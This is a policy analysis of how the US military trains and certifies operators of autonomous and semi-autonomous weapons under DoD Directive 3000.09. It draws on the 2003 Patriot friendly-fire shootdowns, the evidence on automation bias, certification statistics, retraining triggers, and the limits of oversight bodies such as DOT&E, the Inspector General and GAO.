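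The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training. According to the Ministry of Defence, that training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It focused more on generic threats than on the threats Iraq posed or on spotting false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that gave a related explanation: Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

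The most detailed criticism of the training comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. He studied the shootdowns at the request of the general commanding Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, who was worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and information about it was never added to operator training or to tactics, techniques and procedures.

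Hawley also quotes the Army's inquiry, which criticised "rote drills" that gave crews little practice in judgment. Crews and their commanders believed they were ready for combat because they performed the drills well, and the Army's evaluations measured only the drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key control station positions.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to think, while Hawley gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement. They may be measuring from different moments, but neither explains the difference. The difference matters when designing an exercise, because a crew can query a neighbouring unit in a minute but can do little more than follow a habit in 10 seconds.

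### What the inquiries blamed besides training

The British board of inquiry named eight groups of contributory factors. Crew training shares one of them with firing doctrine. The others were:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types found around the world, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.
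- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was working on its own.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
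- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.
- Planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account when they wrote the procedures for returning aircraft.
- Aircrew had misleading instructions about flying without working identification equipment.

The Defense Science Board identified similar problems across the whole air campaign. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence units did not share enough information about what was in the sky. Patriot ran largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust its software, an approach poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

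CNAS (2017) describes the causes as "a complex mix of human and machine failures". Training could not have fixed most of them, including the missing codes and the Tornado's faulty equipment. Better training could have mattered at one point, when the crew decided whether to wait, but waiting meant accepting the risk that a real missile would hit the battery. A crew could reasonably take that risk only if it knew the alarm was doubtful.

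### How much an alarm was worth

A short calculation shows why crews had more reason to doubt the alarm than their training suggested. If a weapon detects every enemy missile, the proportion of its alarms that are real is:

missiles ÷ (missiles + friendly flights × false-alarm rate)

The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic-missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,500 sorties. Even at that rate, only nine of the 11 engagements (82%) were against missiles, and almost one in five was an attack on a friendly aircraft.

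Trusting Patriot was good advice for the war its designers had in mind, where the same error rate would matter much less. With 200 incoming missiles and 2,000 friendly flights, it would produce about 0.1 false alarms, and more than 99.9% of alarms would be real. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system.

These figures are rough because some flights never came near a Patriot battery, others passed several, and crews may have held fire on other false alarms. The 82% also probably overstates the reliability of the anti-radiation missile alarm that the crew saw before firing on the Tornado. None of the eleven engagements destroyed a real anti-radiation missile, so that classification was wrong the one time a US crew fired because of it.

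An instructor could teach this calculation in an hour. It belongs under "limitations", but its result depends on the campaign as well as the weapon, so crews would need new figures before each deployment. Commanders need these figures too, because they decide how readily crews may fire.

### What changed afterwards

The British recommendations mostly concerned aircraft and airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to check its identification signal with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of failure in the equipment. The board asked British liaison officers to follow up on the United States' response to its own findings.

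In the US, Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink the operators' role and develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to an unclassified extract that Hawley quotes.

The Army developed a major software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. It also tried a new coordination centre in the battalion command post, which could take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van.

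The Army then tested the new arrangements in an operational trial. While the test unit prepared, from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team saw it complete its scheduled training without meeting its performance objectives. Instructors spent too little time on the air battle itself, set inadequate standards and gave poor feedback. In the trial, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to such mistakes were "all-too-frequent". The Army Evaluation Center concluded that operators of the upgraded system needed more than the Army's training standard provided.

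According to Hawley, these findings were mostly ignored in the request to release the new software for use. He had found the same pattern in about 20 years of earlier assessments. Reviewers had dismissed problems with human performance as isolated training issues for schools or units to fix later, and in most cases nobody fixed them.

Hawley reports progress by 2007. The Army's air-defence school had begun working to fix training, and plans for new courses put more weight on active thinking and deliberate practice. He describes a demonstration of the new methods in one unit as a "tentative first step".

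### Whether training reduces over-reliance

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations. The Patriot record is good evidence that poor training can encourage this bias, but much weaker evidence that good training can remove it.

The 2006 trial did not test that question, because its crews never received the kind of training that Hawley recommends. The Army had also changed the software and the command arrangements at the same time, so even a good result would not have isolated the effect of training. For Patriot, the claim that practice with surprises makes crews less trusting rests mainly on expert judgment. Hawley has long experience with the system, but he was assessing recommendations from his own project.

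Training may have limited effects because of what the psychologist James Reason, cited by Hawley, called the "Catch-22" of supervisory control. Designers keep people in an automated system to handle situations that the machine cannot, but people who mostly watch the machine work correctly get little practice at this. A course can supply some of that practice in a simulator, but the skills will fade if crews then go back to months of uneventful monitoring.

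A proper experiment would randomly assign operators to a standard course or one that includes false alarms and surprises. Both groups would then work through the same scenarios, which would include some deliberately wrong recommendations. Suppose operators accept 30% of the wrong recommendations after the standard course and 20% after the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 290 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group. In practice they would need more, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

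The experimenters would also have to count how often operators reject correct recommendations. An operator who rejects every recommendation shows no over-reliance, but would have let all nine Iraqi missiles through. A useful course has to make operators better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, because making them more suspicious of every recommendation only replaces one kind of error with another.

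Asking operators whether they feel well prepared is a poor way to decide what to teach them. Hawley warns that people unfamiliar with a system's new functions "don't know what they don't know". The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, would probably have said they felt well prepared.

### General AI courses

The Pentagon also runs or plans several general courses on artificial intelligence, but a certificate in AI literacy would not satisfy paragraph 2.9.b.(7).

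General AI courses are not new. In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered an education strategy with a curriculum that would give service members a basic knowledge of AI, and the Department of Defense responded with its *DoD AI Education Strategy* (2020). More recently, the Department of War has offered all its employees free training on GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, with sessions "designed to build confidence in using AI". That aim is sensible for office staff who avoid a useful tool, but it would be a poor one for a Patriot crew, which already had too much confidence.

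*Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, November 2026) reports on similar plans for the department's cybersecurity workforce.

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 goes further by ordering a curriculum for national security staff. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War are to teach relevant personnel to use AI systems in line with applicable guidance, and to keep them up to date on the most advanced AI. The memorandum does not specify which personnel are relevant or mention particular weapons.

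The curriculum was due in October, but there is no public sign that it has appeared. Graham (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was still working on some "very basic" requirements. It is unclear whether this work is part of the curriculum the White House ordered. The curriculum could also exist but be unpublished.

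A good general course could prepare people for training on a weapon by explaining automation bias, showing why many alarms are false when the event being detected is rare, and teaching officers what to ask about test data. The weapon course could then concentrate on that weapon's specifics. A Patriot operator in 2003 who had learned about automation bias in general would still not have known that a descending Tornado jet could meet the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

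### The objection that learned systems are unpredictable

A serious objection to the directive's approach is that no amount of training can enable operators to predict how a weapon that uses machine learning will behave. Developers train such a weapon's software on examples and do not write out every rule. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were explicit, so an instructor could have given operators a list of them. A neural network that recognises tanks has no comparable list, and its engineers may be unable to explain why it mistook a particular lorry for a tank.

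The difficulty extends beyond machine learning. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, discusses Patriot alongside the shootdowns of three airliners and describes the challenges as inherent to human-machine interaction. If that is right, better training can reduce such accidents but not eliminate them.

The usual reply is that operators need to know a weapon's limits and can leave its inner workings to engineers. Suppose trials show that the radar-hunting drone has a 0.5% chance of attacking each civilian radar it encounters. If the search area contains four such radars, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. A commander who redraws the search area to exclude three of them can cut the chance to 0.5% without knowing how the software recognises a radar.

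This reply is strongest for limits that do not depend on the learned software, such as the amount of fuel on board or a geographic boundary that a separate program enforces. It is weaker for target recognition, because the 0.5% in the example comes from the radars that testers happened to use. A newly installed airport radar might confuse the drone far more often, and neither the testers nor the crew would know until it happened. An enemy would also look for signals that cause mistakes.

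The Congressional Research Service notes that a weapon must be tested again if machine learning alters its operating state. Operators would then need to learn any limits that the new tests show have changed.

The Patriot case partly supports the reply. Testers knew that the system misclassified aircraft, and crews could have learned about these errors without studying the software. But instructors can teach only the limits that testers have found and passed on. If a weapon's developers cannot say under what conditions its error rate holds, a longer course will not solve the problem. The weapon then needs more testing or a different design, or commanders need to confine it to places where it has nothing to attack by mistake, such as an empty stretch of sea.

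## Certifying operators and renewing their training

After a military service has written a course for a weapon, Directive 3000.09 requires it to certify that its own operators have had the training. This requirement applies to every weapon the directive covers. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, three Pentagon officials also check the training before fielding.

### Service certification and senior review

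| | Service certification | Senior review before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 2.9.b.(7) | 4.1.d.(1) and 4.1.d.(4) |
| Weapons | Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers | Autonomous weapons without an exemption |
| Who decides | The military department, Special Operations Command, defense agency or field activity | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
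| What they confirm | Operators have had training in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and TTPs | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its procedures and the training allow appropriate human judgment, and adequate training is available and in use |
| Whose training | Operators | Operators and commanders |
| Waiver for urgent need | None | Yes, under paragraph 4.2 |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior officials' review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably be exempt when guarding an air base. No senior official would then have to review its crews' training.

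Exempting these weapons has a practical justification. Three of the department's most senior officials could not study the training for every homing missile, and the services have decades of experience with defensive guns and missiles. But long experience with Patriot did not keep its training sound, and the exemptions depend on how a weapon selects targets and what it defends, which are poor guides to how hard it is to operate.

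DoD Directive 3000.09 uses the word "adequate" for training only in paragraph 4.1.d.(4), which applies to senior review. Under paragraph 2.9.b.(7), a service certifies that operators "have been trained" in the listed subjects. The stated purpose of that training is to enable operators to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war, so a service would struggle to defend a one-hour slide presentation as sufficient. The directive does not define "adequate", and the main practical difference between the two paragraphs is that in senior review, someone who did not write the course has to judge it.

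The certification paragraph also leaves open whether a certificate means that an operator attended the course or that the operator can use the weapon with good judgment. On the most lenient reading, a service could comply by signing a single page covering everyone who operates the weapon. The directive also allows a service to issue individual certificates with test results, which would be far more informative.

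Senior officials also review these weapons before formal development. They must verify seven things, including that plans for testing are in place, but none of the seven concerns training. This may be because nobody can write a detailed course for an unfinished weapon. A rough estimate of the training needed would still be useful, because the design is much easier to change at this stage. If a drone turned out to need 400 hours of practice, part-time reservists, who typically train about 39 days a year, could not complete it in a year even if they spent all of that time on it.

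Before fielding, the officials must verify that operators and commanders already use the training and that someone periodically reviews it. By then, probably only the test crews and the first unit will have taken the course. The officials can check those crews' results and ask for a schedule of future reviews, but they cannot know whether the course will still work for later crews taught by different instructors.

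### What an urgent waiver leaves in place

Paragraph 4.2 lets any of four officials ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of urgent military need. They are the Vice Chairman and the Under Secretaries for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, and for Research and Engineering. The waiver can lift "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c", which together make up the senior review. It can therefore remove the demonstration that trained people can exercise judgment with the weapon, and the check that their training is adequate.

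The duty to certify operators is in section 2, so under the directive's wording, it still applies when the waiver is used. So do the duties to test the weapon and to periodically review the training for it. A Deputy Secretary might have the authority to make an exception to those duties too, but would have to do so separately.

The remaining duty to certify operators may offer little protection. Suppose a combatant commander needs the radar-hunting drone in six weeks, and the service has time for only a two-week course. The service must still certify the operators, but with no minimum standard, it can do so on the basis of that course alone. The directive does not require a review once the emergency has passed, so the short course could become permanent. A Deputy Secretary who grants a waiver could prevent this by setting an end date and asking for the operators' test results.

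### How much evidence a certificate needs

The directive sets no form, pass mark or expiry date for certification, so a service could rely on attendance lists, though these show only that operators attended. A written exam can show that operators know the weapon's limits, but not that they would remember those limits with a minute to decide. Simulated engagements come closest to testing the judgment that paragraph 2.9.b.(7) describes, and they can include situations too dangerous to stage with live weapons.

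Suppose a service wants to show that an operator makes the correct decision at least 95% of the time. If the trials are independent, an operator whose true rate is exactly 95% has a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or about 4.8%, of getting 59 right in a row. Anyone worse has a smaller chance. Making 59 correct decisions in a row therefore supports the 95% standard with 95% confidence, while 58 falls just short.

Twenty faultless trials support a success rate of only about 86%, because an operator with that rate would still get all twenty right about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, showing a 99% rate takes 299 faultless trials. Showing a 95% rate takes 59 faultless trials, or 93 trials if the service allows one mistake.

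Many good operators would also fail a test this strict. Someone who makes the right decision 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a mistake. Retakes would help them, but would also let more weak operators pass. With three attempts, the chance that someone with a true rate of 95% passes by luck rises from about 5% to 14%. A longer test that allows a few mistakes is better at separating strong operators from weak ones, but at 20 minutes per trial, 93 trials take 31 hours, compared with about 20 hours for 59.

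The mix of scenarios matters as much as the number. Suppose a test has 60 scenarios, three of which contain a false alarm, and the pass mark is 95%. An operator who fires every time gets 57 right and passes. Even an operator who handles all three correctly has shown very little, since three faultless trials support a success rate of only 37%. The service should score real threats and false alarms separately, and include enough of each.

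All these figures assume that trials are independent, which is hard to achieve. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warn that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to "game" it. An operator who remembers that the third aircraft is friendly gets the answer right without using judgment. The same happens if earlier students pass on the answers or a stronger crewmate makes the decisions.

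Decisions within one scenario also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an operator makes 60 decisions, five in each of 12 scenarios, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard approximation divides the number of decisions by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The 60 decisions then provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones, so a faultless score supports a success rate of around 86%, instead of the 95% it would support if all 60 were independent.

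Pooled trial results are better suited to approving a course than to certifying an individual operator. If ten operators each complete six trials without a mistake, the 60 trials are reasonable evidence that the course works on average, but weak evidence about any one operator, because someone who is right only 70% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all six right.

Running more trials does not correct for an unrealistic simulator. If the simulator portrays enemy decoys inaccurately, an operator could pass 299 scenarios and still be fooled by real decoys in combat. A service could use a few live exercises to check whether simulator scores predict how crews perform in the field.

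### How US forces qualify crews

The US Army already has a detailed qualification scheme for Patriot crews, who work through 12 "gunnery tables", or groups of progressively harder tasks. Hawley and Mares describe how the 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment organised them.

| Tables | Deadline after arriving in the unit | What soldiers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| I–IV | 90 days | Pass the basic tasks for their position and fight a low-intensity simulated air battle |
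| V–VIII | 180 days | Know battalion and brigade tactics and fight a medium-intensity battle with their assigned crew |
| IX–XII | 270 days | Know advanced tactics and fight a high-intensity battle with that crew |

Table VIII gunnery certification qualifies a unit to deploy. The U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification* quotes an evaluator who said it means a unit is "trained and ready to assume a real world mission". The tasks include packing up the battery, moving it and setting it up again. A battery must be able to do this, but doing it well does not show that the crew can recognise a false alarm.

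People whom Hawley and Mares interviewed compared Table VIII to a learner's permit. The Army inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to crews who had met such a low standard, which Hawley and Mares say was Table VIII. They warn commanders not to treat certification as proof that a crew is fully qualified.

They also doubt that 270 days is enough even for Table XII. They cite the psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. At that pace, 270 days provides roughly 1,850 hours, although soldiers arrive with some hours from the Army's schools. Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before fully certifying a Patriot tactical control officer. US air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports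 needed 28 to 40 months.

These comparisons show that other organisations considered longer preparation necessary, but not how many errors it prevents. The 5,000-hour figure is also too general to set a standard for a particular weapon. A service could learn more by testing the same operators after 6, 12 and 24 months to see when their decisions stop improving.

The U.S. Army has since added a more advanced six-week course for some officers, the *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course*, partly in response to problems that units reported during the Iraq war. Graduates are supposed to improve training in their own units, so the benefit depends on whether those units give them time to do so.

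Schemes for small drones are newer and much shorter. The Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* introduced six pilot courses and eight certifications. The courses certify Marines while the Corps is still working out the best teaching methods, entry requirements and course length. The Corps also plans to use feedback from the courses to validate the certifications. This is a reasonable way to start with a new kind of weapon, but it means that the first Marines are certified to a standard the Corps has not yet validated.

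The 1st Marine Division's *Attack Drone Operators Course* lasts 15 training days and combines classroom work, simulator practice and live flights. It teaches Marines to fly first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The Marine Corps' *Guidance for the Fielding of the Neros Archer* requires operators of the Archer, one such drone, to first complete a self-paced computer course and have a current medical form. Their units record the qualification in a central training database, with separate codes for operators and instructors. An inspector could use the database to see who is qualified, though a code alone does not show how well that person performed.

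According to the Marine Corps, two drone competitions helped certify 19 attack drone operators and five instructors, and another 14 operators from a Marine expeditionary unit qualified in mid-November 2025. The Corps planned to certify hundreds more over the following months.

These drones are manually guided munitions, so they probably fall outside Directive 3000.09 unless the Corps adds software that follows a chosen target after the video link fails. If it does, the course would need to cover what the software does without the pilot, including how it might switch to the wrong vehicle.

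The U.S. Air Force has a clearer rule on renewal for people who operate defences against small drones. They must recertify on a task only if they have gone more than 366 consecutive days without doing it. Supervisors then evaluate them, train them and evaluate them again. Operators still have annual or other required evaluations, but the 366-day limit would not require them to recertify because of a software update.

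### When software changes faster than training

The directive is much more specific about software than about training. Testers must confirm that the algorithms of AI-enabled weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". For weapons that need senior review, tests must also show before fielding that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Any change to a weapon after initial operational testing requires appropriate new testing to make sure that critical safety features still work.

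The directive requires only that the service review training periodically. It sets no interval and does not tie the review to software releases. The review covers training, doctrine and TTPs, not the operators who have already completed the course. A service could rewrite a course after a software update and leave operators with certificates from the old version.

Other provisions partly fill this gap. Combatant commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with operators' training, so a commander should not order a crew to use a new mode it has never practised. A substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment can trigger another senior review, in which officials would examine the training again. But this second provision does not help with weapons that are exempt from review.

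A service also certifies that operators have been trained in the weapon's "capabilities". If an update adds an important capability, the existing certificate arguably no longer covers the weapon. The opposing argument is that the directive requires operators to "have been trained", which remains true of someone who took the old course. The stricter reading better fits the purpose of certification, because an operator cannot exercise judgment about a function that the course did not cover.

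Software updates are likely to become more frequent. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. If AI also speeds up weapon software development, training courses will go out of date sooner. By comparison, preparing one unit to test a major Patriot upgrade took most of a year.

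### What should trigger retraining

The simplest way to decide when operators renew their training is to set a fixed interval. An annual check is easy to schedule and inspect, and it catches skills that have faded. Hawley and Mares quote the Patriot battalion's own programme, which describes air battle skills as "highly perishable". But a fixed interval doesn't account for changes to the weapon. If a drone receives an update every two months and its operators retrain once a year, they are on average about three updates behind.

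A service could instead require retraining after a break in practice, as the Air Force does. This saves time for people who use the equipment constantly, and it suits routine skills such as launching a drone. It is less suitable for rare decisions, because an operator might watch a screen every week for a year without seeing a doubtful track and still count as in practice.

Retraining everyone after every software release would keep operators current, but with 200 operators, monthly releases and half a day of training each time, it would take 1,200 operator-days a year. Much of that time would go on changes that make no difference to operators. Holding back an update until everyone has trained also reduces safety. If engineers discover that the radar-hunting drone mistakes a common airport radar for a military one, they should be able to install the correction immediately, perhaps with a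 short notice to crews.

Test results could help the service decide which software updates should require retraining. After a software change, testers must identify any new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. A new state might be a mode in which the drone keeps searching after losing its link. The service could require retraining whenever testers find a new state that operators need to understand. Most of the work would be identifying new states, which testers already have to do.

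However, some important changes would not create a new operating state. An update to target-recognition software, for example, could change which vehicles a drone confuses. The service should also retrain operators when tests show that a limit taught in the course has changed. This requires someone to compare each test report with the course, and some changes will be hard to detect. If the chance of attacking a civilian radar rose from 0.5% to 1%, testers would need about 4,700 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

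Training can also go out of date when the software has not changed. An enemy may introduce new decoys, or a weapon may move from a quiet desert to a crowded coast. The directive already requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, and the service could send the findings to instructors as well. This would have helped Patriot crews in 2003. But such information often arrives during a campaign, when early reports may be wrong and commanders can least spare their crews. Crews may get only a short briefing until they can return to a simulator.

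Accidents and near misses are direct evidence that something has gone wrong, so they should prompt at least a review of the course. They cannot be the only trigger, because an accident may already have killed someone and a rare failure may take years to appear. Near misses are useful only if crews report them, and crews may keep quiet if they could lose their certificates by reporting.

A sensible policy would probably combine an annual check with retraining whenever an update changes something the course teaches. Operators could sign a notice for minor updates. Each certificate should also record the software version the operator trained on, so that a unit can quickly see who needs more training. The directive permits all of this but requires very little of it.

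### Who will train operators in future

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who writes the courses and signs the certificates. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the command as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technological change. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to link operators with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation. If the plan works, operators could influence their weapons' design much earlier, but they would also have to adapt to more frequent changes.

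It is not yet clear whether the command would train or certify operators itself. Its "service-like authorities" could include training, as Special Operations Command's do. But its approved mission statement, which Vincent quotes from a memo of 30 November, mentions building and sustaining unmanned capabilities but not certifying the people who use them. Creating a new unified combatant command also requires legislation. Until the law or the directive changes, the services remain responsible for certification.

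If the command were responsible for training, services that buy the same drone could use one course and one pass mark, and operators could move between services without retraining from scratch. The main risk is a conflict of interest. A headquarters that Congress and the Secretary judge by how fast it fields drones would also decide whether crews were ready to use them. Individual services already face this conflict, but a mistake by a central command could affect all of them.

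The services are also creating new organisations. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up a component command. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes an Army memo of 1 October that orders the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The Marine Corps has established a Robotics Integration Group to handle training and standardisation for small drones and counter-drone defences (Marine Corps, 2026). Any of these bodies could run courses, but under paragraph 2.9 the secretary of the military department would still be responsible for certifying operators.

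Some basic training, by contrast, is moving to individual units. The U.S. Army wants units to create their own basic drone qualifications while its aviation centre at Fort Rucker concentrates on advanced courses. Units can adapt quickly to new equipment and local conditions. But a commander who needs operators quickly may be tempted to lower the standard, and two units may mean different things by "qualified". A common final test graded by outside instructors would reduce both problems.

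New career fields may affect the quality of training more than new headquarters do, because specialists who stay in the field for years can gain far more experience than people who operate drones for one assignment. The Navy planned to start its new robotics warfare specialty with a "small and selective" group of sailors (Correll, 2024). According to Vincent, Hegseth announced in September 2026 that every military department would phase in new job categories for autonomy.

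The Marine Corps has so far taken a different approach, opening its attack drone qualification to Marines from any occupation. This spreads the skill quickly and makes a unit less dependent on a few experts, but an infantry Marine who flies drones alongside other duties may get little practice after the course. The services may need both part-time operators for simple drones and specialists for weapons that choose their own targets.

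Training may benefit commanders too. Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, reports that ten warrant officers completed a 19-week course in October and will advise commanders on how to use robotics in operations and training. Chief Warrant Officer 5 Michael Updike, who designed the course, said the Army had noticed a lack of understanding at brigade level and above.

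Such advisers could help the Army meet its duty to ensure that commanders understand a weapon's autonomy. Ten people are too few to advise every brigade, although the Army's acting chief of staff says it is expanding the specialty. A specialist still needs certification as an operator of each weapon, because someone who can build drones and write code may not know how a newly purchased drone reacts when an enemy radar switches off.

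## Checking whether the US requirements are met

No office has the specific job of checking that the services have trained their operators as DoD Directive 3000.09 requires. The services certify their own operators, and the directive does not require them to send the certificates to anyone else. Testers, auditors and congressional committees can each check part of the work, but much of what they learn about individual weapons never becomes public.

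### The services

The services have the most information about training, including the syllabus, the test scores, the accident reports and the names of everyone who has taken the course. They also have their own auditors, inspectors and test organisations. The secretary of a military department can order any unit to retrain, which no outside checker can do.

The services publish mostly good news, such as the Army's announcements about Patriot gunnery certification and the Marine Corps' count of 19 new attack drone operators. Readers cannot work out a pass rate from a count of passes, since 19 certified operators could have come from a class of 20 or a class of 60. They also cannot tell from it what kinds of mistakes the operators made.

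A service inspector who finds poor training ultimately reports to the secretary responsible for certifying the operators. The inspector can still be honest, but this arrangement gives the service a reason to treat the problem as minor, as Army reviewers did for years with Patriot.

The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who is outside the services, could ask each service for its certification records. The directive does not require this, and it sets no form or timetable for the Under Secretary's oversight of training.

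### The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group

The working group supports the senior officials who review certain autonomous weapons, so it can see the evidence on training that a service submits. Its members come from the Department of Defense offices for policy, acquisition, research, legal advice, artificial intelligence and operational testing, and from four parts of the Joint Staff. Neither the Personnel and Readiness office nor J7, the Joint Staff directorate that handles joint training and doctrine, has a seat.

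The group that helps officials decide whether training is "adequate" therefore has no member whose main job is training or who is responsible for the quality of a course. The representative from operational testing will know something about how crews perform, and the group can presumably consult anyone in the department.

Members must be federal employees or service members on active duty. This rule makes it easier to share classified test results but keeps university researchers from joining.

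The working group has little power of its own. It advises a service on whether a weapon needs senior review only when the service asks, and the senior officials make the decision. If a programme office wrongly concludes that its drone is semi-autonomous and never asks, the group may not hear of the drone.

### DOT&E

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing of weapons. It is well placed to judge training because ordinary crews use the weapons in operational tests. A test can show that operators who passed their course still could not use the weapon properly.

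Under paragraph 2.5 of the directive, DOT&E oversees the standards for these tests and sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. It approves test plans only for the largest programmes and others it has chosen to oversee. A small attack drone may fall into neither group. The service must still test the drone realistically, but DOT&E may never examine the results.

In its public annual report for fiscal year 2013, DOT&E judged that Patriot training was still inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements. That was ten years after the shootdowns in Iraq and six years after Hawley described the Army's first steps towards better courses. The office has been less open about details since its report for fiscal year 2021, when it began producing a controlled edition containing information that the public edition leaves out.

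DOT&E has limited power to stop a programme, though its findings can embarrass one. By law, a major programme cannot move to full production until DOT&E has reported on its operational testing, but the department can proceed even if the report is unfavourable. DOT&E also cannot order a service to rewrite a course or withdraw an operator's certificate.

### The cuts to DOT&E

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said he made the cuts because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

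The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut DOT&E further, reducing its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The services run their own operational tests, and review by a second set of officials can delay a weapon that troops need. This is a real argument for removing duplicated work, but an independent check is meant to duplicate some of it. A service that wants to field a drone quickly has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favorably, whereas DOT&E does not have to meet the fielding deadline.

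The effect on training is hard to measure. The directive still gives DOT&E the same duties, and a smaller office could concentrate on the riskiest weapons. But it will probably have fewer people to watch crews during trials. Human performance takes time to assess because evaluators usually have to talk to operators to find out, for example, why they trusted a false alarm, whereas they can count missile hits from a data file.

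### The Inspector General and the Government Accountability Office

The Pentagon's Inspector General can audit any service's compliance with the directive, see classified records and compel contractors to produce documents. The directive applies to the Inspector General's office as part of the department, but gives it no specific role in checking weapons or training.

The inspector general's independence has limits. The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit to protect sensitive operational plans or certain other national security information, and must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. The office can recommend that a service retrain its crews but cannot order the retraining.

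In 2020 the Inspector General published an audit of how the department governed its artificial intelligence work and protected its data and technology. Those subjects matter for weapons, but the audit did not check whether operators understood the weapons.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, so its staff do not work for the Secretary of Defense. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), GAO examined training records from seven Air Force drone units and found that, on average, only 35% of their pilots had completed the training for all of their required missions. Staff shortages had left many pilots with too little time to train.

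These drones were remotely piloted, and GAO was not testing compliance with Directive 3000.09. Still, the finding suggests that certificates alone are not enough to show that operators are fully trained. All of those pilots had qualified to fly, but a list of qualified pilots would not have shown which missions they had not trained for.

GAO also found, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the department had not formally defined or identified its wider AI workforce. An inspector cannot check whether a group has had its training until someone has decided who belongs to it. This matters more for the analysts and planners who use decision-support software than for weapon operators, whom a unit can name.

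GAO can publish recommendations and track whether the department adopts them, but it cannot enforce them. It does most of its work because Congress requests it or a law requires it, so a committee that wants an audit of operator certification can ask for one.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The public does not know which autonomous weapons have been through senior review since 2023, so it cannot know what training the reviewers have judged adequate.

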